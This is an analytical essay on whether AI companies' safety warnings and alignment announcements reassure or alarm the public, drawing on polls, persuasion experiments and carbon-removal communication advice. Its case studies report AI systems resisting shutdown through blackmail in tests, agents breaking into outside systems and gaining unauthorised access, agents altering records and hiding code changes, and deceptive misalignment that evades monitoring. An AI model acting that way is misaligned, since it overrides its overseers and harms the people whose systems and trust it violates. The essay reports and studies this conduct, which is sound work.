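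Field chose the WIRED article as a neutral baseline because it doesn't mention existential risk, but it may not be neutral, since it is about a way to make AI safer. The comparison would overstate how much the warnings alarmed people if the article reassured its readers, and understate it if the article alarmed them.

There were no significant differences between the texts. Experts became slightly more concerned overall, but this could have been chance. Only 87 of them continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. By the formula above, a comparison between two groups of that size is likely to detect a difference only if it exceeds 0.8 standard deviations, which is as large as the gap between having safeguards and having none in the experiment by Dreksler and colleagues. Field's experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the WIRED article reassured anyone. Experts' views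 may also be harder to change than the public's, and the technique was meant to stop people from misusing AI, not to stop AI from escaping human control.

Two more recent experiments didn't test whether proposing a solution changes how people see the risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varied the features of proposed AI regulations to see which ones people would support. Participants said whether they considered AI an opportunity or a risk before they saw the proposals. That order can show whether worried people prefer stricter rules, but researchers would have to ask again afterwards to learn whether the proposals changed how worried people were. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), 635 Chinese adults read about either visible or invisible AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and AI itself.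 Zhang measured trust in AI and in science, and didn't vary whether people heard of a remedy.

The largest of these projects tested a related claim, made by some critics, that speculation about human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that found no such distraction. People can evidently worry about more than one danger from AI. An alignment proposal deals mainly with the danger of losing control of AI, so even if it eased that fear, people could still worry about jobs, children and bias, and still want rules to deal with them.

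## Do safety announcements by AI companies reassure people or alarm them?

The public hears about AI safety largely from the companies that build AI. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and security, and that no incident had prompted the delay. But anyone who read only the ABC News headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), could easily assume that something had gone wrong.

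When an AI company announces a safeguard, it also admits that its product needs one. The company has an interest in persuading customers, investors and regulators that the safeguard works. If the danger sounds impressive enough, the announcement may also make the product seem more powerful.

The earlier formula for overall risk shows why trust in the company matters so much. Suppose two people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and have not thought about remedies. An AI company then announces a safeguard. Both take this as a sign of danger and raise their conditional estimate to 25%, but they also think the safeguard would halve the risk if the company used it properly. One trusts the company and thinks there is an 80% chance it will do so, while the other thinks the chance is 10%.

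| | Calculation | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | – | 20% |
| Listener who trusts the company | 25% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) | 15% |
| Listener who doesn't | 25% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) | about 24% |

The announcement reassures the first person and alarms the second. The break-even point is a 40% chance of use, as in the earlier arithmetic.

### Why people might believe the warning and doubt the promise

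The distrustful listener in this example believes the company about the danger but not about the safeguard. That is reasonable if the company has something to lose by admitting the danger and nothing to lose by promising a safeguard.

People seem to be more easily persuaded by a speaker who has nothing to gain. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the powers of the courts and told them it came from either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when arguing for weaker courts, which would have benefited criminals, but was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when arguing for tougher courts.

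Distrust may also fade. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles, attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared about a month later, apparently because students remembered the claim better than who had made it. Later researchers could reproduce this only under certain conditions. If it happens with AI, someone who dismisses a chief executive's warning as hype may remember only the warning two months later.

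Neither experiment was about AI, and the AI experiments described earlier provide little evidence about how people respond when the speaker is a company. Brodeur and colleagues, for example, compared a scientist with a journalist, neither of whom was selling anything.

AI companies start with little public trust. According to Semafor, only 27% of Americans in a 2026 Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In February, 58% told YouGov (2026) that they had little or no trust in AI. When CBS News asked Americans why AI companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers. People with these views are probably hard to reassure. But none of these questions was about a particular company, and someone can distrust an industry while thinking one company in it is more careful than the others.

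### Three statements by Amodei

In August 2026 Amodei posted a long message on X about why the public disliked AI. According to Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, he denied that warnings by him or other chief executives were to blame. He thought the industry had not yet delivered enough of its promised benefits, such as cures for diseases. He also pointed out that he had written one major essay on AI's risks and one on its benefits.

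A month later, Amodei (2026) published a much more alarming essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the incident that horrified the focus groups. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might take over the entire internet by secretly controlling other people's computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

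The essay then proposed a remedy in three steps:

- Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

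Anthropic could take only the first step by itself. The other steps depend on its competitors, Congress and China, so a reader who trusted Anthropic completely might still have little faith in the plan.

Amodei's November sequel, covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), added the training delay, but some specialists found the essay too reassuring. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, objected to its suggestion that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that this would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei simply asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

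Other critics had accused Amodei of frightening people in September. Both complaints could be right, because specialists who already expect disaster may notice the promises, while newspaper readers notice that the head of an AI company is worried.

### The argument that admissions frighten people

*Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) appeared in the magazine Noema two days after the September essay. Gardels, the magazine's editor, says Amodei acknowledged that humans "are losing control" of the newest models. Amodei had described this only as a possibility, writing that AI's growing role in building AI, if left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

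There is good reason to expect AI companies' admissions of risk to alarm people. A warning from the person with the most to lose is hard to dismiss, and it becomes simpler and more frightening as others repeat it. The remedy spreads less easily because it is complicated and depends on promises. Gardels welcomed the idea of a pause but doubted that anyone could develop and enforce enough safeguards to keep AI under control.

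The difficulty with the argument is that the public would have heard alarming news about AI companies even if Amodei had said nothing. By the time he wrote, people had already heard that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, had resigned on 8 September and accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a post that went viral. A company that refused to discuss the subject might even have worried the public more.

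Companies can also confuse people by changing their tone. Parra-Orlandoni (2026) points out in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic damage" and, six days later, announced that outside evaluators would test its models and safeguards. The warning described AI as a danger to civilisation, but the announcement treated it as a risk for professionals to assess and manage. Someone who took the warning seriously might find the announcement inadequate.

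### What airlines kept out of their advertisements

Gioino thinks Amodei should learn from airlines. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make customers think about a crash. Safety information later went into compulsory onboard briefings, which airlines turned into short films and songs.

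In the 1980s, while hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, Pan Am broke the taboo on advertising safety with a campaign assuring passengers that its flights were secure. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

Gioino argues that the word "safety" makes people think of danger, even if they weren't already. By presenting itself as the safe AI company, Anthropic implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. This may still be good for business. Amodei has told Fortune that the company's focus on safety reassures corporate customers, who are choosing between suppliers and want the less risky one. But people who are only deciding whether to fear AI may take the same claim as a sign that AI is dangerous, so it could hurt the reputation of AI in general even if it helps Anthropic's.

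The history shows what airlines believed would put customers off, not how customers actually reacted. Pan Am's campaign is also a poor parallel for Amodei's warnings, because Pan Am promised safety and then suffered a disaster, whereas Amodei said a disaster was possible. A closer parallel to Pan Am would be a laboratory that announces it has solved alignment and then loses control of a model.

Airlines could also leave safety out of their advertisements because government inspectors and accident investigators were dealing with it in public. AI has much less public oversight of this kind. The airlines also wanted to sell tickets, whereas a campaigner who wants stricter laws may be glad if the word "safety" makes people think of danger.

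### Warnings as a sales pitch

A more cynical reading is that companies frighten people on purpose, or at least profit from it. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a technology powerful enough to end civilisation must also be able to handle routine work such as office email. OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public, and investors want to hear that they are buying something extraordinary. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real and that the people who warn of them may not intend their warnings as advertising.

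Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race down. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story.

University of Washington researchers disagreed about this when UW News asked them about the hacks for *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026). Ryan Calo wondered whether OpenAI was trying to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's, though he also found the agents' behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah partly agreed with critics who think the big laboratories use fear to distract people from harms AI already causes, but he thought the security problems were real and could be more devastating.

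The sales-pitch argument removes the main reason to trust an admission, which is that making it hurts the speaker. The criminal in the experiment was persuasive because tougher courts were bad for criminals. If frightening claims are good for AI companies, a listener learns very little from their warnings, as with the campaigner described earlier, who wanted a new law anyway. A listener who accepted this would leave the conditional estimate in the earlier arithmetic at 20%. If they also thought there was only a 10% chance that the company would use the safeguard properly, their overall estimate would be 19%, almost unchanged by the announcement.

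The argument is weak because it can explain nearly any behaviour, since someone who calls a company's warnings advertising could just as easily call its silence a cover-up. Serazio's own research is also in tension with it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, including ones in which AI organises a book club or helps a child to write a fan letter. Companies evidently make AI look friendly when they advertise it to the general public, though fear may impress investors.

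Some of Amodei's proposals, such as letting outsiders inspect a company and postponing a model, would also be a burdensome way to advertise, which makes them more informative than a warning alone. Karpf's point still applies, though, because slowing every company down may benefit whichever one is ahead.

### What the polls show

Opinion polls can at least show whether the public became more worried. In polling with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) reports a sharp rise in the share of people who think AI does more harm than good. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Tangermann (2026) gives the exact figures from that survey, which reached 3,488 adults in June, in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*.

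YouGov's question is closer to the subject of Amodei's warnings. It measures how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov put it to 20,810 American adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and to another 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives more recent figures for liberals and conservatives separately.

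| Share of Americans who | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Pew, from Tangermann) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in June 2026 |
| Are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023 | 43% in November 2023 |
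| The same, liberals only (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in 2026 |
| The same, conservatives only (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in 2026 |

These figures give some support to Amodei's claim that warnings weren't to blame. The heads of AI companies kept warning about catastrophe between 2023 and 2025, yet the share of people who saw more harm than good in AI fell by nine percentage points. In May 2023, the heads of the leading laboratories signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Six months later, Americans were no more concerned about extinction than they had been in April.

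Concern may already have been high when the April poll was taken, because a widely reported open letter had called for a pause in AI development days earlier. In Britain, YouGov (2023) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and the share who chose robots or AI rose by ten points in 2023. The earlier British figures predate ChatGPT's release, so people may have been reacting to the chatbot, the warnings, or both.

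Amodei's own explanation, that the industry hasn't delivered enough benefits, also has little direct evidence. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey in which 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Opinion still turned more negative in 2026. Amodei could reply that a helpful chatbot is a much smaller benefit than a cure for cancer.

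### Before and after the September essay

Several polls measured Americans' concern about AI in the weeks after the essay. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll taken after the warnings. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported a similar finding by Politico. In a poll of 18–21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

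These numbers aren't comparable with ones from earlier in the year because the questions differ. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasised findings about daily life, trust and jobs, and subtracting an answer about jobs from one about human survival wouldn't show how opinion changed. Even with identical questions, two polls of 1,500 people each can differ by nearly four percentage points by chance.

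There is no sign that the promised safeguards made people lose interest in regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to what Amodei had proposed. He probably wasn't the source of that view, because 71% had already told YouGov (2026) in May that AI was moving too fast. But we can't rule out a small fall in support for regulation, because we don't know what people would have said if he had written nothing.

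Even a poll taken just before and just after the essay could not isolate the effect of safety talk, because Coxon had resigned four days earlier and the public was still learning about the hacks. A rise in concern could come from the hacks, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, or the news coverage that connected them.

Job fears are another possible cause. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades and 5% expected more. Someone who fears losing their job may say that AI does more harm than good without having heard of alignment. The heads of AI companies have also predicted job losses, so job fears partly result from their statements, though not from their statements about safety.

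More people are also using AI, and the evidence on how this affects opinion is mixed. In 2023, according to YouGov, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But YouGov (2026) found in March that people who had never used AI were especially likely to expect it to harm society.

Growing use of AI could raise worry in polls even if no company made an announcement. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of adults use AI often and 63% of them worry about extinction, compared with 37% of everyone else. Overall, 42% of adults would be worried. If the share of frequent users doubled to 40% and the new ones became as worried as the existing ones, the overall figure would rise to 47%.

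The difference between liberals and conservatives is the most useful clue in these polls. Warnings from AI companies were available to everyone, but between 2023 and 2026 concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Warnings that alarmed everyone equally would not explain this difference. Trust in the speaker might explain it, since liberals in the focus groups were more willing to believe the heads of AI companies. Solution aversion might also explain it, because the warnings often came with calls for regulation. Or liberals may have become more suspicious of technology companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

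### How many people think AI is under control?

If safety announcements reassure people, some of those who aren't worried should say that the companies have AI under control. In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the extinction statement that the heads of the laboratories had signed, and asked them whether they agreed with it and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, with some answers able to fall under more than one.

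| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

The 8.8% is about 30 people, or less than 3% of all participants. Most of them thought humans would control AI simply because humans program it, and only a few mentioned regulation. But one person argued that companies "clearly can control exactly what it does" because they had filtered out illegal and sexual content. This person took a visible safeguard against one problem as evidence that companies could prevent all the others.

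The percentages count only the reasons people gave. Rethink Priorities warns that people may give reasons they thought of only after making up their minds, and someone can believe that AI is under control without mentioning it. The participants also came from an online panel and were not representative of the country.

In a newer survey, from October 2025, Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 American adults directly about control. SmarterArticles reports that 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. This figure can't be compared with the 8.8%, because everyone answered the question and nobody had to think of the idea themselves. But it suggests that a company announcing a new method of control is addressing a public that mostly expects control to fail.

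## How should laboratories and researchers present alignment proposals?

The best way to present an alignment proposal depends on what the presenter wants from the audience. Some presenters want people to have accurate beliefs about the danger and the remedy, while others want them to act, such as by signing a petition or supporting a law. Much of the advice is the same for both, but it differs when the news is good. If a method works and developers will use it, people should conclude that the overall risk is lower. That will satisfy a presenter who wants accurate beliefs, but a campaigner may see it as a loss of support.

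### When accuracy and campaigning conflict

In the earlier arithmetic, a listener put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% if nobody did anything more, and thought an alignment method would halve it. A campaign to make every developer use the method could reduce the risk by:

conditional risk × effectiveness × (1 − chance of use without the campaign)

| Chance that developers use the method anyway | Overall risk | What a campaign could still achieve |
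|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 9 points |
| 40% | 16% | 6 points |
| 90% | 11% | 1 point |

In the first two rows, an honest account of the method gives campaigners a good argument for adopting it. In the last row, pressing for adoption achieves little, and people who want to reduce the remaining risk should support something else. Campaigners who want to halt AI development have a reason to omit the method in all three rows, because news of progress weakens their argument. But if they omit it, their audience will believe that the risk is 20% when the evidence supports a lower figure.

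Campaigners don't have to hide reassuring evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of such AI. On the book's website, *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?* calls the real situation "messy and ambiguous", because some versions of Claude act to protect their own harmlessness in some contexts, while other versions try to kill their operators in different contexts.

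Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more positive about today's systems. He calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but remains very worried about future ones. The AI researcher Owain Evans similarly told Qureshi in an interview that alignment is impressive today but far from reliable enough for systems that will make much more important decisions. In one of Evans's examples, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

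Hubinger and Evans both distinguish what works now from what will work later. An audience that hears only "alignment is going well" can't tell which the speaker means.

### Advice from carbon removal

Researchers who study carbon removal have already written advice on describing a partial remedy. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and communication*, a chapter of the report *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, restate seven lessons from the previous edition:

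- Be careful with terminology.
- Talk about carbon removal in context.
- Give information, and listen to what the public says in return.
- Talk about benefits, including side benefits.
- Talk about drawbacks too.
- Do not weaken support for cutting emissions.
- Avoid calling a method natural or unnatural.

The new edition reviews 75 papers from 2023 to 2025 and adds detail to some of these lessons. Communicators should say what they don't know as well as what they do, and make field trial data easy to get. They should also be careful with appeals to urgency, which can make people either accept carbon removal or worry that it will distract from cutting emissions.

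Most of these lessons apply easily to AI, but the sixth, to protect support for a policy, doesn't. That is a campaigner's aim. In climate policy it rarely conflicts with accuracy, because carbon removal can offset only a small share of emissions and the rest have to be cut. Nobody knows whether alignment methods will likewise solve only a small part of the problem and leave the rest to regulation. A researcher who promised never to weaken support for AI regulation might have to play down a method that worked.

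Many people try to follow the sixth lesson by saying "we need to do both". Markusson and colleagues, in *Beyond 'doing both'*, argue that this phrase is empty unless the speaker says how much each part can contribute. In one of their examples, Carbonfuture, which runs a carbon removal marketplace, compares the problem to a basin filling with water, where people must turn off the tap and also unplug the drain, but doesn't tell readers that the tap matters far more.

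Markusson and colleagues sort such statements into four grades, from vague to fairly clear. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for AI.

| Grade | What people say about carbon removal | An AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Buying time | Removal can make up for slow emissions cuts | "We can build now, because better AI will help us solve alignment later." |
| Just do both | We need removal and emissions cuts | "We need technical safety and regulation." |
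| Both, with urgency | We need removal and rapid, deep cuts | "We need technical safety and strong regulation soon." |
| Cuts first | Cuts matter most, and removal is limited | "Outside checks matter most, and training methods can't replace them." |

Even the fourth grade doesn't satisfy them, because "cuts first" doesn't specify which industries must cut, by how much or when. They want communicators to state the relative size of each contribution, in numbers or words, and to name the companies and countries that stand in the way. They also recommend separate targets for removal and for cuts, so that progress on one can't hide a lack of it on the other.

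Newspapers often present emissions cuts and carbon removal as both necessary without comparing their importance. Bellamy and colleagues checked articles from eight major newspapers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Of these articles, 86% mentioned the need to reduce emissions, and fewer than 5% presented removal as an alternative. But only 51% mentioned how important emissions cuts are compared with removal.

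AI communicators will find it harder than climate communicators to state what share of the problem each solution would address. Carbon removal and emissions cuts are both measured in tons of carbon dioxide, so people can add them up, but a training method and a law have no common unit. The closest substitute is to say which failures the method prevents and which it leaves for others to address.

Markusson and colleagues warn that careful wording can't prevent complacency by itself. They wrote an opinion piece and didn't test whether better wording changes what people believe.

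### A checklist for alignment proposals

Combined with the experiments described earlier, this advice suggests five things that a description of an alignment proposal should include.

| What to include | What it means | What the advice rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk | How likely and how bad the harm would be if nobody did anything more | Experiments on phone radiation, in which answers depended on whether the question counted precautions |
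| Results so far | What the method did, in which tests and on which systems | Experiments in which overselling geoengineering lowered support for emissions cuts, and in which people backed a carbon tax more after learning that an easier policy would achieve little |
| What remains | Failures that the method doesn't prevent or that nobody has tested | An experiment in which a balanced account of geoengineering didn't lower support for emissions cuts; the advice to state shares is an argument |
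| Who must act | Which developers, governments or members of the public must do something, and whether they have agreed to | Mostly analogy with climate messages that gave readers a part to play |
| Signs of failure | What result would show that the method doesn't work, and what would happen next | Argument only |

None of these experiments was about alignment, so even the first three items depend on an analogy. The phone-radiation experiments also concerned how to ask people about risk, and readers of a news article may not need the same distinction spelled out.

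The last item has the least evidence behind it but is easy to put into practice. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows how a company can do it. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, explained how it would compare the two, and stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. In October it announced that it had met the goal. The goal concerned misuse rather than alignment, and Anthropic judged its own success, but readers knew in advance what would count as success.

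### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP.

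The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. The team would use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, and would search automatically for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

The announcement did well on the first and third items of the checklist. It said that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction, that nobody had a way to control such a system, and that success wasn't guaranteed. It also gave reasons for optimism: some ideas had shown promise in "preliminary experiments", measures of progress were becoming more useful, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. But it gave no results from those experiments.

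The announcement also specified who would act, with OpenAI promising the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". A hurried reader could mistake this for a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised share would be only 2% of the total. The announcement gave outsiders no way to check whether the team received the promised share.

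In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. The promises about who would do the work and with what resources, which readers had to take on trust, failed first. Their failure didn't show that the research plan was wrong.

OpenAI did address failure in a footnote, where it wrote that solving the problem included convincing other researchers that it was solved. If OpenAI wasn't highly confident in its solutions, it hoped the findings would help people "plan appropriately". OpenAI could more usefully have said what progress it expected after one or two years, and what it would do if there was none.

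Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since pursued the idea of automating alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods it found beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure, and contrasted them with problems where people struggle to judge whether a solution works.

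Their title includes "well-characterized", which tells readers about this limit. Anthropic's public announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), left that phrase out of its title and added "reliably". Its text says that the success of alignment research is extremely hard to measure, but many people will see only the headline.

### A perfect score on one test

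In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from many companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed Claude's training to prevent this. Anthropic first trained Claude on examples of AI systems behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests, which reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15% of cases. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

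Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with far less data by training on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. This is more encouraging because the training was so different from the tests. The model also did better on a wider assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

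The technical report has a frank section on limitations. Its methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in how its training is scored. They might work less well on more capable models, and a score of zero is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations". The report is less complete on the other items. According to the report, today's models aren't capable enough for such failures to be catastrophic, but it doesn't estimate the danger from later models. It expresses hope that other companies will use similar methods, but doesn't specify what result would make Anthropic change course.

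The version for general readers, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, gives similar results in a different order. It reports in its third paragraph that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a "perfect score" on the test, and warns near the end that alignment is still an unsolved problem.

The score is less impressive because, according to the technical report, Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The perfect scores of later models are therefore better evidence, because Anthropic hadn't prepared them for the test in this way.

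Reactions to *Teaching Claude Why* varied. One Hacker News commenter wrote, "This lowers p(doom) for me", where p(doom) is their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Another joked that Anthropic was teaching Claude to maximise shareholder value. The Jerusalem Post kept the main caveat, describing the advances as necessary steps rather than a complete solution. The first commenter may have been right to lower their estimate, since the method had worked better than people might have expected, but a perfect score on one test justifies only a small change.

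Events that summer showed why the caveats belong near the top. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In separate Anthropic case studies, AI agents in simulated workplaces altered records and hid a code change. These findings don't contradict the blackmail results, but they would have surprised a reader who took "perfect score" as a measure of Claude's character more than one who knew what the test covered.

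### "Often generalizes poorly"

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI model), is more pessimistic about the same company's training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is consistent with the May report, although a journalist could compare the two and conclude that Anthropic had contradicted itself. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that training on scenarios close to the test did little to improve Claude's behaviour in other situations, while training on advice did more. A good summary would specify the kind of training and how much the tests differed from the training examples, which "alignment training works" and "alignment training doesn't work" both leave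 out.

Lindsey specifies which problem remains unsolved. Companies can catch some bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning out. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity, and wants results that help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

A company has no commercial interest in admitting that its training generalises poorly, so the admission is more believable. But poor generalisation also strengthens the case for Lindsey's own line of research. Readers can allow for this incentive more easily if researchers state who will work on the remaining problem.

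### Rewriting an overconfident summary

Here is an invented announcement from an imaginary laboratory:

> Our new training method stops AI from lying. Deception fell to zero in tests, removing one of the biggest obstacles to safe superintelligence. People can now look forward to AI they can trust.

A version that follows the checklist might read:

> AI systems far more capable than today's could deceive people and do enormous harm. Our researchers' estimates of the chance that this will happen without better safeguards range from 2% to 40%. In 1,000 short test conversations, a model trained with our new method never lied, while the same model without it lied in 120. We haven't tried the method on long tasks or larger models, and it doesn't stop people from misusing AI. We will use it in our next model, but other companies would need to adopt it too. Outside evaluators will test that model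 in March. If it lies in more than 1% of their conversations, we will delay its release.

The new version replaces "zero" with the number of tests because a model that rarely fails can pass every test. If the model lied in 0.3% of such conversations, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no lies in 1,000 of them (0.997^1000). If it had a million such conversations a day, it would lie in about 3,000 of them.

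The second version is more than three times as long, and many readers will see only a headline. "New training stopped an AI from lying in short tests" is hardly longer than "New training stops AI from lying", and it keeps the most important limit.

Nobody has tested these two versions on readers. The second might leave some readers more worried than the first, especially those who had never thought about AI deceiving anyone. That added worry isn't a reason to prefer the first version if the communicator wants readers to have accurate beliefs.

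### Writing for other researchers

Specialists already know why alignment matters, so they need less explanation of the danger and more detail about a method's assumptions. But they can still misunderstand each other about how dangerous the situation is. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, wrote about "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. He called it an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that researchers should be able to avoid.

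Yudkowsky objected that Christiano himself agreed this was the default result of training a powerful system to pursue almost any goal. He imagined that a newcomer who trusted Christiano because of his "reassuring moderate tone" would conclude that a system trained in the ordinary way wouldn't turn on people unless somebody added something unusual to it. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano was assuming safety techniques nobody had invented yet, and that many readers therefore greatly underestimated how hard Christiano thought alignment was.

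Christiano stood by what he had meant, but changed the sentence because two people had found it misleading. He compared the problem to opening a malicious file that makes a computer record everything its owner types. This may well happen without precautions, but good programmers should be able to prevent it. He also denied that "most ways of building a powerful AI end badly" implies "our attempt to build a useful AI will end badly". Another participant pointed out that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet almost no newly finished bridge does. Someone replied that new bridges stand only because engineers know how to design them.

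Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two claims. Yudkowsky was talking about the risk if extensive precautions aren't taken, while "strange" and "avoidable" describe how well safeguards could work. Christiano could have made the two claims separately: "Without extensive precautions, this could easily happen. I think we can find precautions that work, but we don't have them yet."

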